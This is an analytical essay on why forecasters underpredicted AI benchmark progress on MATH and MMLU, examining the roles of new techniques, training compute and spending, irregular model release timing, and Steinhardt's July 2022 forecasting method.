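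Developers have more recently turned to reasoning training, which rewards a model for long chains of working that end in correct answers. This produced another large gain on a new test, FrontierMath, where the early jump by OpenAI's o3, a model trained this way, surprised forecasters. The jump was 2.4 in log-odds by Epoch AI's measurement and 2.8 by OpenAI's, about as large as MATH's in 2022, although o3 may also have benefited from more computing power. The surprise was much smaller across many tests together, since the trend in Ho and colleagues' combined scale only slightly underpredicted progress in the year of o3's jump.

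### Setting the allowance without counting twice

An allowance for new techniques needs to include how often they arrive as well as how much each one adds. In his July 2022 forecast, *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt guessed that large papers devoted to mathematics appeared about 1.1 times a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the ten months from August 2021 to June 2022 is 40%, of exactly one 37%, of two 17%, and of three or more about 7%. If each paper adds 1.0 in log-odds and nothing else changes, the record would rise from 6.9% to 16.8% after one paper, 35% after two and 60% after three.

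This gives a median of about 17% and a 95th percentile of about 60%. The median is only 4 points above the crowd's, so a forecaster who made this allowance would still have guessed far too low. But the actual score of 50.3% would have fallen inside her 90% interval, whereas the crowd had thought even 20% very unlikely. This mostly supports the forecasters' defenders on the median and supports their critics on the upper tail. Both inputs date from 2022, so the exercise shows how an allowance changes a forecast but can't prove that a careful forecaster would have chosen these numbers.

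Once a test has a track record, forecasters can use it to estimate the rate and size of gains from new techniques, and published results sometimes show how much room is left. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva model scored 43.4% on MATH by voting among its 256 attempts at each problem. For at least 68% of the problems, one of those attempts had the right answer and sound reasoning, so a better way of choosing among them could add up to 25 points without any improvement in the model. Steinhardt used this figure in July 2022 and guessed that training with a better balance between model size and data would add about 4 points. He thought it was easy to imagine a gain of more than 14 points in a year if a large organisation tried, and fairly plausible that the gain would exceed 21. The actual gain was 19.3 points.

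He treated the list of possible improvements and the past rate of progress as two estimates of the same year's progress, and chose a forecast between them rather than adding them together. A past trend already includes gains from new techniques, so adding a separate allowance for them counts those gains twice. The MATH trend from March 2021 to June 2022 included chain-of-thought, voting and training on mathematics. Extending it in log-odds gave 89.1% for June 2023, compared with an actual result of 69.6%, and adding one more technique with as large an effect as voting would have raised the forecast to 94%.

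A forecaster should therefore add an allowance for new techniques to her median only when she has no trend to extend, or when the trend comes from a period without new methods. Otherwise she should use the allowance to widen the upper end of her range. She should leave out methods already in the combined baseline, and count several versions of the same idea only once, such as further practice problems for a model that has already read the mathematical web. She should also leave out gains that come simply from a larger model, because her projection of training compute will cover them.

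## Projecting spending: how much came from larger training runs?

Larger models cost more to train, so projecting training compute requires projecting spending. One possible explanation for the low forecasts is that forecasters extended past scores without considering how much more developers would spend on the next models. If budgets were about to grow quickly, a trend based on cheaper models would give forecasts that were too low. Spending explains a particular miss only if developers used more compute than forecasters expected and the extra compute raised scores above the forecast.

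### From dollars to scores

A training budget pays for a certain number of arithmetic operations, depending on the price of chips. Training a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters.

A developer with more money can build a bigger model, use more text, or do both. Before 2022 most developers built bigger models. Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, had 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but trained on the same amount of text. DeepMind then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and reported the results in the Chinchilla paper of March 2022. The best models came from increasing parameters and text in equal proportion as compute grew,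 so a developer with four times the compute should double both.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher, December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^24 |

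Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU and Gopher 60.0%, although Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and used only slightly more compute. Almost all of the 7.5-point gain came from using compute more efficiently, so a forecaster who had predicted spending perfectly would still have missed it. PaLM came too early to benefit from this finding. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, PaLM's compute would have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens.

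OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 36 times Chinchilla's. The general trend gives a similar number. *Forecasting AI Forecasting*, using Epoch AI's data, finds that the training compute of leading models has grown 4.9-fold a year, and puts xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Following that trend back from Grok 3's release in February 2025 to GPT-4's in March 2023 gives 2.2 × 10^25.

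The cost estimates are rougher. One XPT team put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million, and Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at $60 million, according to Hadshar. If that run was GPT-4, spending rose about 13-fold while compute rose about 67-fold, so each dollar bought about five times as much compute. The two cost figures probably rest on different methods, so this split between spending and compute per dollar is approximate.

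### What forecasters expected developers to spend

Both geopolitics questions in Steinhardt's 2021 Hypermind contest were about compute. One compared the largest American and Chinese machine-learning experiments, and forecasters expected China's to be larger by 2025. They were probably wrong, since Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was Grok 3, from an American company.

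The other question was how fast the compute used in the largest experiments would grow. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that this compute was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing nearly elevenfold a year. Eli Lifland, the contestant who had complained about Hypermind's cap, was less confident than the crowd that growth would continue at or near this pace. He thought companies would soon reach the limit of what they could afford.

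The Hypermind crowd seems to have expected training compute to grow faster than it did, yet it forecast 12.7% on MATH. This is the best direct evidence against spending as the cause of the 2022 miss, although it rests on one contestant's description of the crowd's forecast.

The XPT results show the opposite. Forecasters predicted how much developers would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The table compares their predictions with Epoch AI's estimates.

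| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | $35 million (median for 2024) | $60 million (median for 2024) | $60 million (estimate for 2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91% |

The experts here include specialists in nuclear weapons, climate and biology, because too few AI specialists answered to give a separate figure. The growth ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's is an 80% interval, while the others come from the groups' median 5th and 95th percentile forecasts for 2024 and 2050.

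The cost of the largest run so far can't fall, so if Epoch AI's estimate is right, the answer for 2024 was at least $60 million. In that case, the superforecasters' median was already at least $25 million too low before 2024 began, and the experts' median allowed for no growth after 2023. For 2030, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion during the tournament. If spending keeps growing, that discussion will have made their forecasts less accurate.

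The teams discussed spending in their written reasons. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that the old trend required an experiment costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion by 2021, far above GPT-3's cost. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suspected that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon stop paying for it. One team cited strong competition among well-funded companies as a reason to expect more spending.

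The Chinchilla paper also lowered some forecasts. One team reasoned that developers would not have enough text to properly train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, so models would get smaller and use less compute. It concluded that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla." The paper implies that more compute requires more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, training with GPT-4's estimated compute would take over 8 trillion tokens, six times what Chinchilla used. But the paper also showed that a dollar of training could buy a better model than previously thought, which gave developers a reason to spend more. OpenAI has not disclosed how it dealt with the shortage of text.

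Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares these forecasts with those of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2020, Cotra forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that spending would then double every 2.5 years. The superforecasters' medians implied a doubling every 8.4 years. Many of them applied a modest multiplier to current costs, whereas Cotra worked backwards from what companies could afford and what a very capable model would be worth to them. However, in 2022 she lowered her probability of a billion-dollar run by 2025, and in 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the largest run was still less than a tenth of the $1 billion she had forecast.

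The superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy. Their median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, and by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure was already outside their 90% interval. Some participants used old data and forecast future prices above the current ones. The two medians, $35 million and 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar, imply a training run of about 2.5 × 10^25 operations by the end of 2024. That is about the size of GPT-4, which was released 21 months before the deadline. Grok 3, released two months after the deadline, used about 19 times as much computation.

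The product of two medians isn't necessarily the median forecast for compute, and the chip question was about retail prices, which large companies don't pay. But these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### The overpredicted hardware questions

Metaculus forecasters expected too much growth in computing hardware, but this can be consistent with the XPT result. Their questions, as Prieto describes them, concerned supercomputers and the computation available per dollar from the best graphics chips, not how much an AI company would spend on one training run. A forecaster could overestimate how quickly chips would improve and still underestimate training budgets.

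The Metaculus tournament's hardware forecasts were too high overall, while the XPT's forecast of computation per dollar was too low. These results on chip prices may not really conflict, because the questions used different dates and definitions. Still, they don't provide a simple way to correct chip-price forecasts, and the evidence that forecasters underpredicted compute comes mainly from the XPT's forecasts of spending.

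### MATH in 2022

Minerva's 50.3% on MATH was published in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT and the surge of investment that followed. Higher spending could still have contributed to the result, because Minerva was built on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, a large amount for the time.

Minerva's smaller versions show that this part was small. The largest version was almost nine times the size of the 62-billion-parameter version but scored only 6.9 percentage points higher. By the formula above, training the 62-billion-parameter version took about 3 × 10^23 operations, including its additional training on mathematical text. GPT-3 took about the same number in 2020. A laboratory with GPT-3's compute could therefore have beaten the crowd's median of 12.7% by about 30 points if it had known the techniques.

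Scaling can probably add more than the 6.9 points. Google trained both versions of PaLM on almost the same amount of general text, so the larger one had far less text per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. The larger version was also trained on less mathematical text, and its answers were chosen by a vote among 64 samples instead of 256. If Google had increased the text in proportion to the parameters, the larger model would probably have gained more, but it would have needed about 75 times the compute of the smaller one instead of nine times.

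Knowing future spending exactly would not have made the 2021 forecast accurate. A forecaster also needed to know how much more compute would raise scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues' paper had found that larger models scored only slightly higher on MATH. A careful forecaster who expected budgets to grow tenfold would still have predicted a low score.

### MATH in 2023

Larger training runs mattered more the following year. OpenAI reached 69.6% by further training GPT-4 on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Steinhardt later guessed how much different factors contributed to the gain, which he counted as 18 points.

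| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Better balance of model size and text | +4 |
| Larger model | +5 |
| More training text | +2 |
| Further training on worked solutions the model had written itself | +8 |
| Less text specific to mathematics | −1 |

On this account, 11 of the 18 points came from a larger and better-balanced training run. Steinhardt had considered both changes in July 2022, in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He estimated that a better balance would add 4 points, because Chinchilla had performed about as well as a PaLM-style model four times its size, and that a larger model would add a couple of points. He doubted that either would happen, since both were expensive.

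His estimate of the gain from a larger model assumed the same amount of training text, as with the two versions of PaLM. He later called this an oversight, because developers usually train larger models on more text. The 2 points for more text in the table correct for it. The table is one person's judgement about a model whose size and training data are secret, so individual rows could easily be wrong by several points.

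The forecasts made in the summer of 2022 were fairly close to the result, so there was also little error for spending to explain. Spending is more likely to explain the crowd's error on MMLU.

### MMLU in 2023

Steinhardt credited GPT-4's MMLU record mainly to scale, and thought he had probably slightly underestimated how much scale would help.

The scores available in 2022 allow a rough check. In Steinhardt's list of MMLU results, two versions of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task scored 43.2% (6.7 billion parameters) and 53.9% (175 billion parameters). If both were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one used 26 times as much compute. After the correction for guessing, their scores differ by 0.67 in log-odds, or 0.47 for each tenfold increase in compute.

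GPT-4 probably used about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla. At a slope of 0.47 per tenfold increase, that would raise Chinchilla's 67.5% to about 80%. Compute would then account for about 12 points of the record's 19-point rise, and other changes for the rest. The slope is weakly supported because it comes from only two models, and it may be too shallow because the larger GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size.

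On the same slope, the Hypermind crowd's median forecast of 72.5% corresponds to a model trained with 3.9 times Chinchilla's compute. PaLM had already used 4.3 times Chinchilla's compute in April 2022, so a developer could have roughly matched the forecast by using PaLM's compute with Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to training data. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their median left almost no room for training runs larger than PaLM's.

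The crowd's median of 72.5% would have been too low even if nobody had trained GPT-4. A comment under Steinhardt's forecast noted that Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further to follow instructions, reached 75.2%. Flan-PaLM was no larger than PaLM, and its paper appeared in October 2022, two months after the Hypermind questions closed. GPT-4 widened the miss to 13.9 points.

### Progress per dollar

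A defender of the forecasts could argue that forecasters were right about the technology and wrong only about spending. If they based their forecasts on $10 million models and companies then spent $60 million, progress per dollar might have been about what they expected. It might even have been lower, with the larger budgets hiding the shortfall.

The MMLU record gives this argument some support. From GPT-3 to Chinchilla, compute less than doubled and the score rose by 23.6 points. From Chinchilla to GPT-4, compute rose about 36-fold and the score rose by 18.9 points. Measured in log-odds with the correction for guessing, the two gains were similar, at about 1.4 and 1.2. Someone who knew how much compute GPT-4 would use, and expected the returns of 2020 to 2022 to continue, would therefore have overestimated its score.

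Larger training runs don't explain why forecasters underpredicted progress on MATH in 2022. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva beat GPT-3 by 38 points with about the same compute, so progress for a given amount of compute was much faster than the crowd had forecast. Steinhardt's review of the first year didn't list increased investment among the reasons for the misses.

For the other forecasts, nobody can tell how much of the error came from misjudging spending, because the contests asked about scores and spending in separate questions. A forecaster who expects 80% on MMLU if budgets triple, and 70% if they don't, has to combine the two into one distribution, and nobody can tell from the result whether the spending estimate or the expected scores were wrong. Organisers could find out by asking for a score conditional on the best model's training compute.

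The XPT also asked about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. The question covered only ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. OpenAI had found a 44-fold improvement in about seven years, and some participants thought that pace would be hard to sustain. The superforecasters' answers implied that compute needs would shrink by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch AI's range for language and vision models was 1.6 to 4.5. Some of this gap comes from the narrower question, but the gap still suggests that the superforecasters expected little from either larger budgets or better methods.

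### Forecasting compute first

A forecaster should predict the training compute of the best model at the deadline, then the score a model trained with that much compute is likely to get. In the summer of 2022, the calculation for MMLU would have gone as follows.

1. The largest published language model was PaLM, at 2.5 × 10^24 operations in April 2022.
2. Researchers had estimated that the compute of leading models doubled about every six months. Fifteen months of growth gives 1.4 × 10^25 by the end of June 2023, or 24 times Chinchilla's compute.
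3. The two GPT-3 models suggest a gain of 0.47 in log-odds per tenfold increase, which makes 0.66 for a 24-fold increase.
4. Adding 0.66 to Chinchilla's score gives a forecast of about 79%.

The result was 86.4%, so this forecast would have been almost 8 points too low, while the Hypermind crowd's was 13.9 points too low. The projected compute is reasonably close to outside estimates for GPT-4, so most of the remaining error comes from converting compute to score, which is generally the weaker step. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that a model's compute, suitably scaled, predicts performance on over half of the tasks it studied with an error below 10%. Errors were much larger on some tasks, particularly multiple-choice ones, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

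A trend in past scores already reflects the usual growth in compute, just as it reflects the usual flow of new techniques. A forecaster should adjust the trend only if she expects compute to grow faster or slower than it did over the period the trend covers. If budgets stopped growing, for instance, extending the trend would predict too much progress.

Secrecy makes the method harder to apply than it was in 2022. Google and DeepMind published the number of parameters and training tokens for PaLM and Chinchilla, so anyone could compute the operations, but OpenAI published neither for GPT-4. Developers may also train models that they never release. Cotra thought unreleased runs were likely to cost two to eight times as much as the largest public ones. The XPT question included unreleased runs, but participants gave them little attention in their written reasons. A forecaster now has to estimate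 a range for the compute of the current best model and include that uncertainty in the forecast.

Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer. Majority voting, for example, raised the largest Minerva's MATH score with no extra training, but used 64 times as much compute per question. More recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers can often raise a score by letting them write more. For such models, a forecaster needs to know how much compute a developer may use on each question, including any limit set by the benchmark's rules.

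## Timing: how irregular model releases affect a dated forecast

A forecaster can know which techniques and how much compute will produce the next record and still miss, because a contest counts only scores published by its deadline. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced Google's mathematics model, Minerva, on June 30, 2022, the same day Steinhardt's first questions resolved, apparently by coincidence.

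### The record one day earlier

If the MATH question had resolved on June 29, the answer would have been below 10%. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best published score before their own. In the June 1, 2022 version of *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite 8.8%, PaLM's score, as the previous best. The crowd's median forecast of 12.7% would therefore have been 4 to 6 points too high. Because the question resolved a day later, the forecast was almost 38 points too low.

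Drori and colleagues also reported a much higher score of their own, 81.1%, but it was not comparable. They had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, write a program for each problem and then ran it, which the ban on calculators rules out. They tested only 90 problems, 15 from each of six subjects, and left out any that contained images. When a program gave a wrong answer, they added solved examples to the prompt and let Codex try again, so the method relied on knowing the right answer.

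The published record was also below the 19.1% that OpenAI's latest public model could score. Drori and colleagues were already using that generation of models by June 1, so somebody could have published a score near 19% before Google's announcement. The crowd's forecast would then have been about 6 points too low on June 29.

### Why the best score moves in steps

A benchmark record stays flat until somebody publishes a better score. On MMLU, the record of 48.9% from October 2020 stood for 14 months, until Gopher scored 60.0% on December 8, 2021. Sixteen weeks later, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, which remained the record for almost seven months, until Flan-PaLM beat it.

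A benchmark record stays flat between model releases and jumps when a better model comes out, so a trend line fitted to it runs above the record just before a release and below it just after. Even a forecast that gets the trend right can therefore miss by a large part of a jump on any given date. The MMLU record rose from 48.9% to 67.5% in two jumps of 11.1 and 7.5 points, while the jump on MATH was more than 40 points.

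Steinhardt estimated how often such steps occur in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He counted the language-model papers since the start of 2019 that had set records across a broad range of tests:

- GPT-2, in February 2019
- GPT-3, in March 2020
- UnifiedQA, in May 2020
- Gopher, in December 2021
- Chinchilla, in March 2022
- PaLM, in April 2022

Six papers in about three and a half years is a rate of 1.7 a year. He then assumed that papers arrive at random at that average rate, which makes their number follow a Poisson distribution. If λ is the yearly rate and *T* the number of years, the chance of exactly *n* papers is

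(λ*T*)^*n* × *e*^(−λ*T*) / *n*!

With λ = 1.7 and *T* = 1, there is an 18% chance of no paper, a 31% chance of one, a 26% chance of two, and about a 25% chance of more than two.

Steinhardt used the same method for papers devoted to mathematics, at a rate of 1.1 a year, and got a 33% chance of none in a year. If the two kinds of paper were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. He put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%, because he expected a year without one kind to be more likely to lack the other. He also thought that developers of a new language model might not test it on MATH, or might leave out some of Minerva's methods. He therefore set the 12th percentile of his forecast at 55%, less than five points above the record.

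Six papers allow only a rough estimate of the rate. A 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.3 papers a year, so the chance of a year without one could be anywhere from 4% to 48%. The papers were also unevenly spaced, with none for 19 months and then three in five months. At a steady rate of 1.7 a year, a wait of at least 19 months should occur only about 7% of the time. Laboratories may be responding to one another or to the same new chips, which would make long gaps and clusters more common than a steady rate implies.

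### A forecast with two cases

In August 2021, a forecaster could have considered two cases for the next ten months. In the first, to which she gives probability *q*, a laboratory publishes a specialised mathematics model and the record score on the MATH benchmark ends between 30% and 60%. In the second, no laboratory does, and the record ends between 7% and 15%. For simplicity, we can treat every score within each range as equally likely.

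When *q* is below one half, the median is in the lower range, at 7 + 4/(1 − *q*). When *q* is above 5%, the 95th percentile is in the upper range, at 60 − 1.5/*q*. The table shows how both change with *q*.

| Chance of a specialised model (*q*) | Median (%) | 95th percentile (%) | Chance of a score above 50.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.2 | 15.0 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 11.4 | 45.0 | 3.2% |
| 15.5% | 11.7 | 50.3 | 5.0% |
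| 30% | 12.7 | 55.0 | 9.7% |
| 40% | 13.7 | 56.3 | 12.9% |
| 60% | 35.0 | 57.5 | 19.4% |

The 95th percentile jumps as soon as *q*, the chance of a specialised model, passes 5%, but the median hardly moves until *q* reaches 50%, when it jumps from 15% to 30%. A forecaster who gave a specialised model slightly more than a 15% chance would have had a score of 50.3% inside her 90% interval, with a median lower than the crowd's. One who gave it a 30% chance would have matched the crowd's median of 12.7%. The crowd's median was therefore compatible with a sensible view of the risk, and the crowd's mistake was to put almost no probability on scores above 20%.

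It is unclear whether a *q* above 15% was reasonable at the time. At Steinhardt's rate for mathematics papers, there is about a 24% chance of two or more papers, which would have lifted the record past 30%. But that rate dates from 2022, and the range of 30% to 60% is easier to choose in hindsight. The best evidence available in 2021 was the early jump on LAMBADA.

A single-peaked curve can't express this view. A bell curve centred on 12.7% needs a standard deviation of 23 points to include 50.3%. That places 40% of its probability on scores below the existing record, which are impossible, and another 23% on scores between 15% and 30%, where the forecaster expects no result. Hypermind also capped the width of its curves, so some forecasters may not have been able to enter even this one.

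The logarithmic scoring rule measures how much a forecast loses by having the wrong shape. The two-case forecast with *q* = 16% outscores a bell curve centred on 12.7%, with a standard deviation of eight points, by 0.9 if the record ends at 8.8% and by 8.8 if it ends at 50.3%. Widening the bell curve to 23 points nearly closes the gap at 50.3%, but increases the gap at 8.8% to 1.8.

The interface only partly explains the crowd's error, because a crowd's combined forecast can have two peaks even when each member's forecast has one. Evidently few of the 60 to 70 participants centred their curves near 45%. If one in six had, the combined forecast would have given 50.3% a reasonable chance.

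### Can timing explain the low medians?

When model releases are irregular, a release just before a deadline makes forecasts look too low, and one that slips past the deadline makes them look too high. Over many questions, timing alone should produce some very large misses and still leave about half the results below the forecast median. But Hypermind's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were all too low in both rounds.

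Another test is how much earlier each question would have had to resolve for its median forecast not to be too low. The table gives the first release known to have passed each median. It leaves out the August 2022 forecast for MATH, which was only 5.5 points too low, so a modest delay at OpenAI could have made it too high.

| Forecast | Median (%) | Release that passed it | Time before the deadline |
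|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7 | Minerva, June 30, 2022 | same day |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1 | Gopher, December 8, 2021 | almost 7 months |
| MATH, June 2023, made in 2021 | 21 | Minerva, June 30, 2022 | 12 months |
| MMLU, June 2023, made in 2021 | 63.4 | Chinchilla, March 29, 2022 | 15 months |
| MMLU, June 2023, made in 2022 | 72.5 | Flan-PaLM, October 2022 | 8 months |

Only the 2022 miss on MATH depended on a coincidence of timing. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the crowd would have looked slightly optimistic that year, but its median for June 2023 would still have been 49 points too low. On MMLU, laboratories passed all three medians months before the forecast dates.

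The two-case forecast leads to the same conclusion. If the chance of a specialised mathematics model was 30% over the first ten months and the monthly chance stayed constant, the cumulative chance would have reached 54% by June 2023, 22 months after the forecast, and the median would have been at least 32%. The crowd's median for that date was 21%, in the gap between the two cases. Forecasters who disagreed about *q* could have produced a combined median of 21%, but on average they must have thought a breakthrough less likely than this reading of their first forecast implies.

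### One release, several misses

Three models settled all six of Hypermind's forecasts for MATH and MMLU. In 2022, Minerva set the MATH record and Chinchilla set the MMLU record. GPT-4 set the 2023 MMLU record, and OpenAI then trained it further to set the MATH record, so a single model settled four of the six. If a forecaster's medians were right, three independent releases would all exceed them one time in eight, while the results of six independent questions would all exceed them one time in 64.

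Minerva's announcement brought new records on MATH, on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, and on GSM8K, where the best score rose from 74.4% to 78.5%. A forecasting contest with a question on each test would have had three surprises on the same day.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much such overlap weakens the evidence. If every pair of *n* forecast errors has a correlation *r*, their average is only as informative as

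*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent errors. Six questions with a correlation of 0.2 are worth three independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for these contests, but the shared models suggest that it was high.

The overlap is a weaker excuse for the worst misses than for the low medians. The three results above the crowd's 90% intervals each came from a different model, and three separate releases would rarely surprise well-calibrated forecasters that badly. The releases are not fully independent, though, since laboratories build on one another's methods. Prieto's comparison of question categories remains the better evidence that the medians were low, because his benchmarks included image tests such as COCO, which language models did not affect.

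### Scores that exist before anyone publishes them

OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model in March 2023. Hypermind's second round closed on August 14, 2022, so the model that would set the MMLU record was at or near the end of its training when the crowd forecast 72.5%. By then, much of the uncertainty was about whether OpenAI would publish a score before the deadline, and outsiders didn't know how good the model was.

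Some people did know, including the forecaster who skipped the MMLU question for that reason. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether the forecaster should have withdrawn. One argued that prediction markets encourage insider trading because it makes the forecasts more accurate. Another replied that someone who learns a secret under a confidentiality agreement owes a duty to the company that shared it, whatever the market allows.

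One more informed forecaster among dozens would barely have moved the crowd's median, but withdrawals because of private knowledge remove the best-informed people from the questions where their information matters most. An organiser can partly correct for this by asking participants to report such withdrawals without revealing what they know. Several reports on one question would suggest that an unpublished result exists, though reporting could itself breach a participant's confidentiality agreement.

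The rules for MATH and MMLU counted a score if a laboratory had reported it in a paper or an official announcement, even if it never released the model. Forecasters therefore had to predict what laboratories would publish, which depends on their incentives as well as their technology. Those incentives are easy to misjudge. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast for Cybench, a test of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the few dozen written rationales and found that many respondents had expected laboratories to keep quiet about high scores to avoid scrutiny. Many of the same respondents also failed to extend the existing trend, so misjudging incentives explains only part of the 20-point miss.

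Scores can also be missing because nobody ran the test. The 2025 result on RE-Bench, which measures models' machine-learning engineering, came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. The median forecast of 1.1 was almost identical to the result of 1.13, on a scale where 1 matches human experts, but fuller testing could have shown that the forecast was too low.

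### Forecasting the release, then the score

A forecaster should first estimate how many record-setting results laboratories will publish before the deadline, and then the score for each possible number. For example, Steinhardt estimated in July 2022 that the MMLU record had been rising by 1.2 points a month, or 14.4 a year, with 1.7 releases a year. That is about 8.5 points per release.

| Releases by June 2023 | Probability | Score (%) |
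|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 67.5 |
| One | 31% | 76.0 |
| Two | 26% | 84.4 |
| More than two | 25% | 92.9 or higher |

Flan-PaLM and GPT-4 each raised the record that year, to 75.2% and then 86.4%, both within about two points of the table's values. The match is partly luck, because real steps vary in size. With equal steps, a fourth release would take the score past 100%, so a forecaster who wants the upper end of the range should measure the steps in log-odds.

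The median of this table is 84.4%, but the chance of at most one release is 49%, so cutting the release rate from 1.7 to 1.65 would drop the median to 76.0%. A forecaster should therefore spread the score in each row over a range and distrust any median that moves by eight points when an input barely changes.

More frequent releases don't justify forecasting a score above the trend unless the forecaster has a reason to expect the trend itself to speed up. The trend already includes the gains from these releases, so releasing more often only divides the same gain into smaller steps.

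Releases now come much faster than in 2022. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many tests, for about a year. Epoch AI reports that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. As of July 2026, those 17 changes averaged roughly seven a year. The table compares the two rates, assuming random arrival.

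| Time until the deadline | Chance of no new record at 1.7 a year | Chance of no new record at 7 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 87% | 56% |
| 3 months | 65% | 17% |
| 6 months | 43% | 3% |
| 12 months | 18% | 0.1% |

At the 2022 release rate, the record would probably not move before any deadline less than about five months away, so the median forecast should have been the current record. At the recent rate, that holds only for deadlines less than about five weeks away. The probability of no release falls below 5% after 21 months at the old rate and after about five months at the recent one. For deadlines beyond that, a smooth trend is adequate.

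These figures describe the lead on a combined index, and the record on any single benchmark will usually change less often. A new leader can also raise the score only slightly. Epoch AI lists the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to October 2025, with gaps of 16 to 104 days between them. The index rose by 13.7 points over that period, of which o1 contributed 6.0 and the last model on the list, GPT-5 Pro, only 0.3. A forecaster who counts releases without considering how much each one raises the score will be too confident about where the score will be in three months.

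Developers also hold back some of their strongest models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software faults before its public release. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It warns that the true gap may be larger, because leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

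The effect of a withheld model on a dated forecast depends on the question's rules. If any officially reported score counts, as it did for MATH and MMLU, a laboratory can set the record with a model that nobody outside it can use. If the organisers must run the test themselves, the same model may not count until months later. A forecaster should first find out which rule applies, then use past results under that rule to estimate how often qualifying scores are published.

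## Combining the corrections, and how later forecasts have done

Adding up the corrections for scale, starting point, new techniques, spending and timing would count some progress more than once, because the corrections overlap. Steinhardt's forecast of July 17, 2022, published with his reasons in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, is a good example of how to combine them. A year later, he checked both the numbers and the reasons.

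### One hour in July 2022

Steinhardt spent an hour on the forecast with his research group. They listed considerations, looked up facts, wrote down initial forecasts, discussed them and forecast again.

For MATH, they asked why Minerva had done so well and whether each cause could produce further gains. Their central guesses for five possible improvements add up to about 23 points. A laboratory would probably not manage all five within a year, so Steinhardt's median forecast was a gain of 21 points if Google or another large organisation kept working on the test. He gave a 25% chance of a gain below 14 points and a 20% chance of a gain above 28.

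Extrapolating the past trend at 60% of its earlier pace gave a second estimate of 71%, matching the one from his list of improvements. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the 60% was a guess. Half the earlier pace gives 67.7%, and three quarters gives 76.4%.

He also looked at Minerva's mistakes. The group estimated that calculation errors caused about 30% of them, so fixing those alone would add about 15 points. Steinhardt then lowered the forecast to account for a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, and considered raising it because he had underestimated progress before. Finally, he moved it part of the way towards the Metaculus crowd's median of 74%.

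| Chance that the result is lower | First version (%) | After moving towards Metaculus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (12% in the first version) | 55 | 55 |
| 33% | 63 | 66 |
| 50% | 71 | 73 |
| 80% | 80 | 84 |
| 90% | 89 | 90 |

The result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his final forecast. It would have fallen at about the 47th percentile of his first, so on this question the crowd's opinion made his forecast slightly worse.

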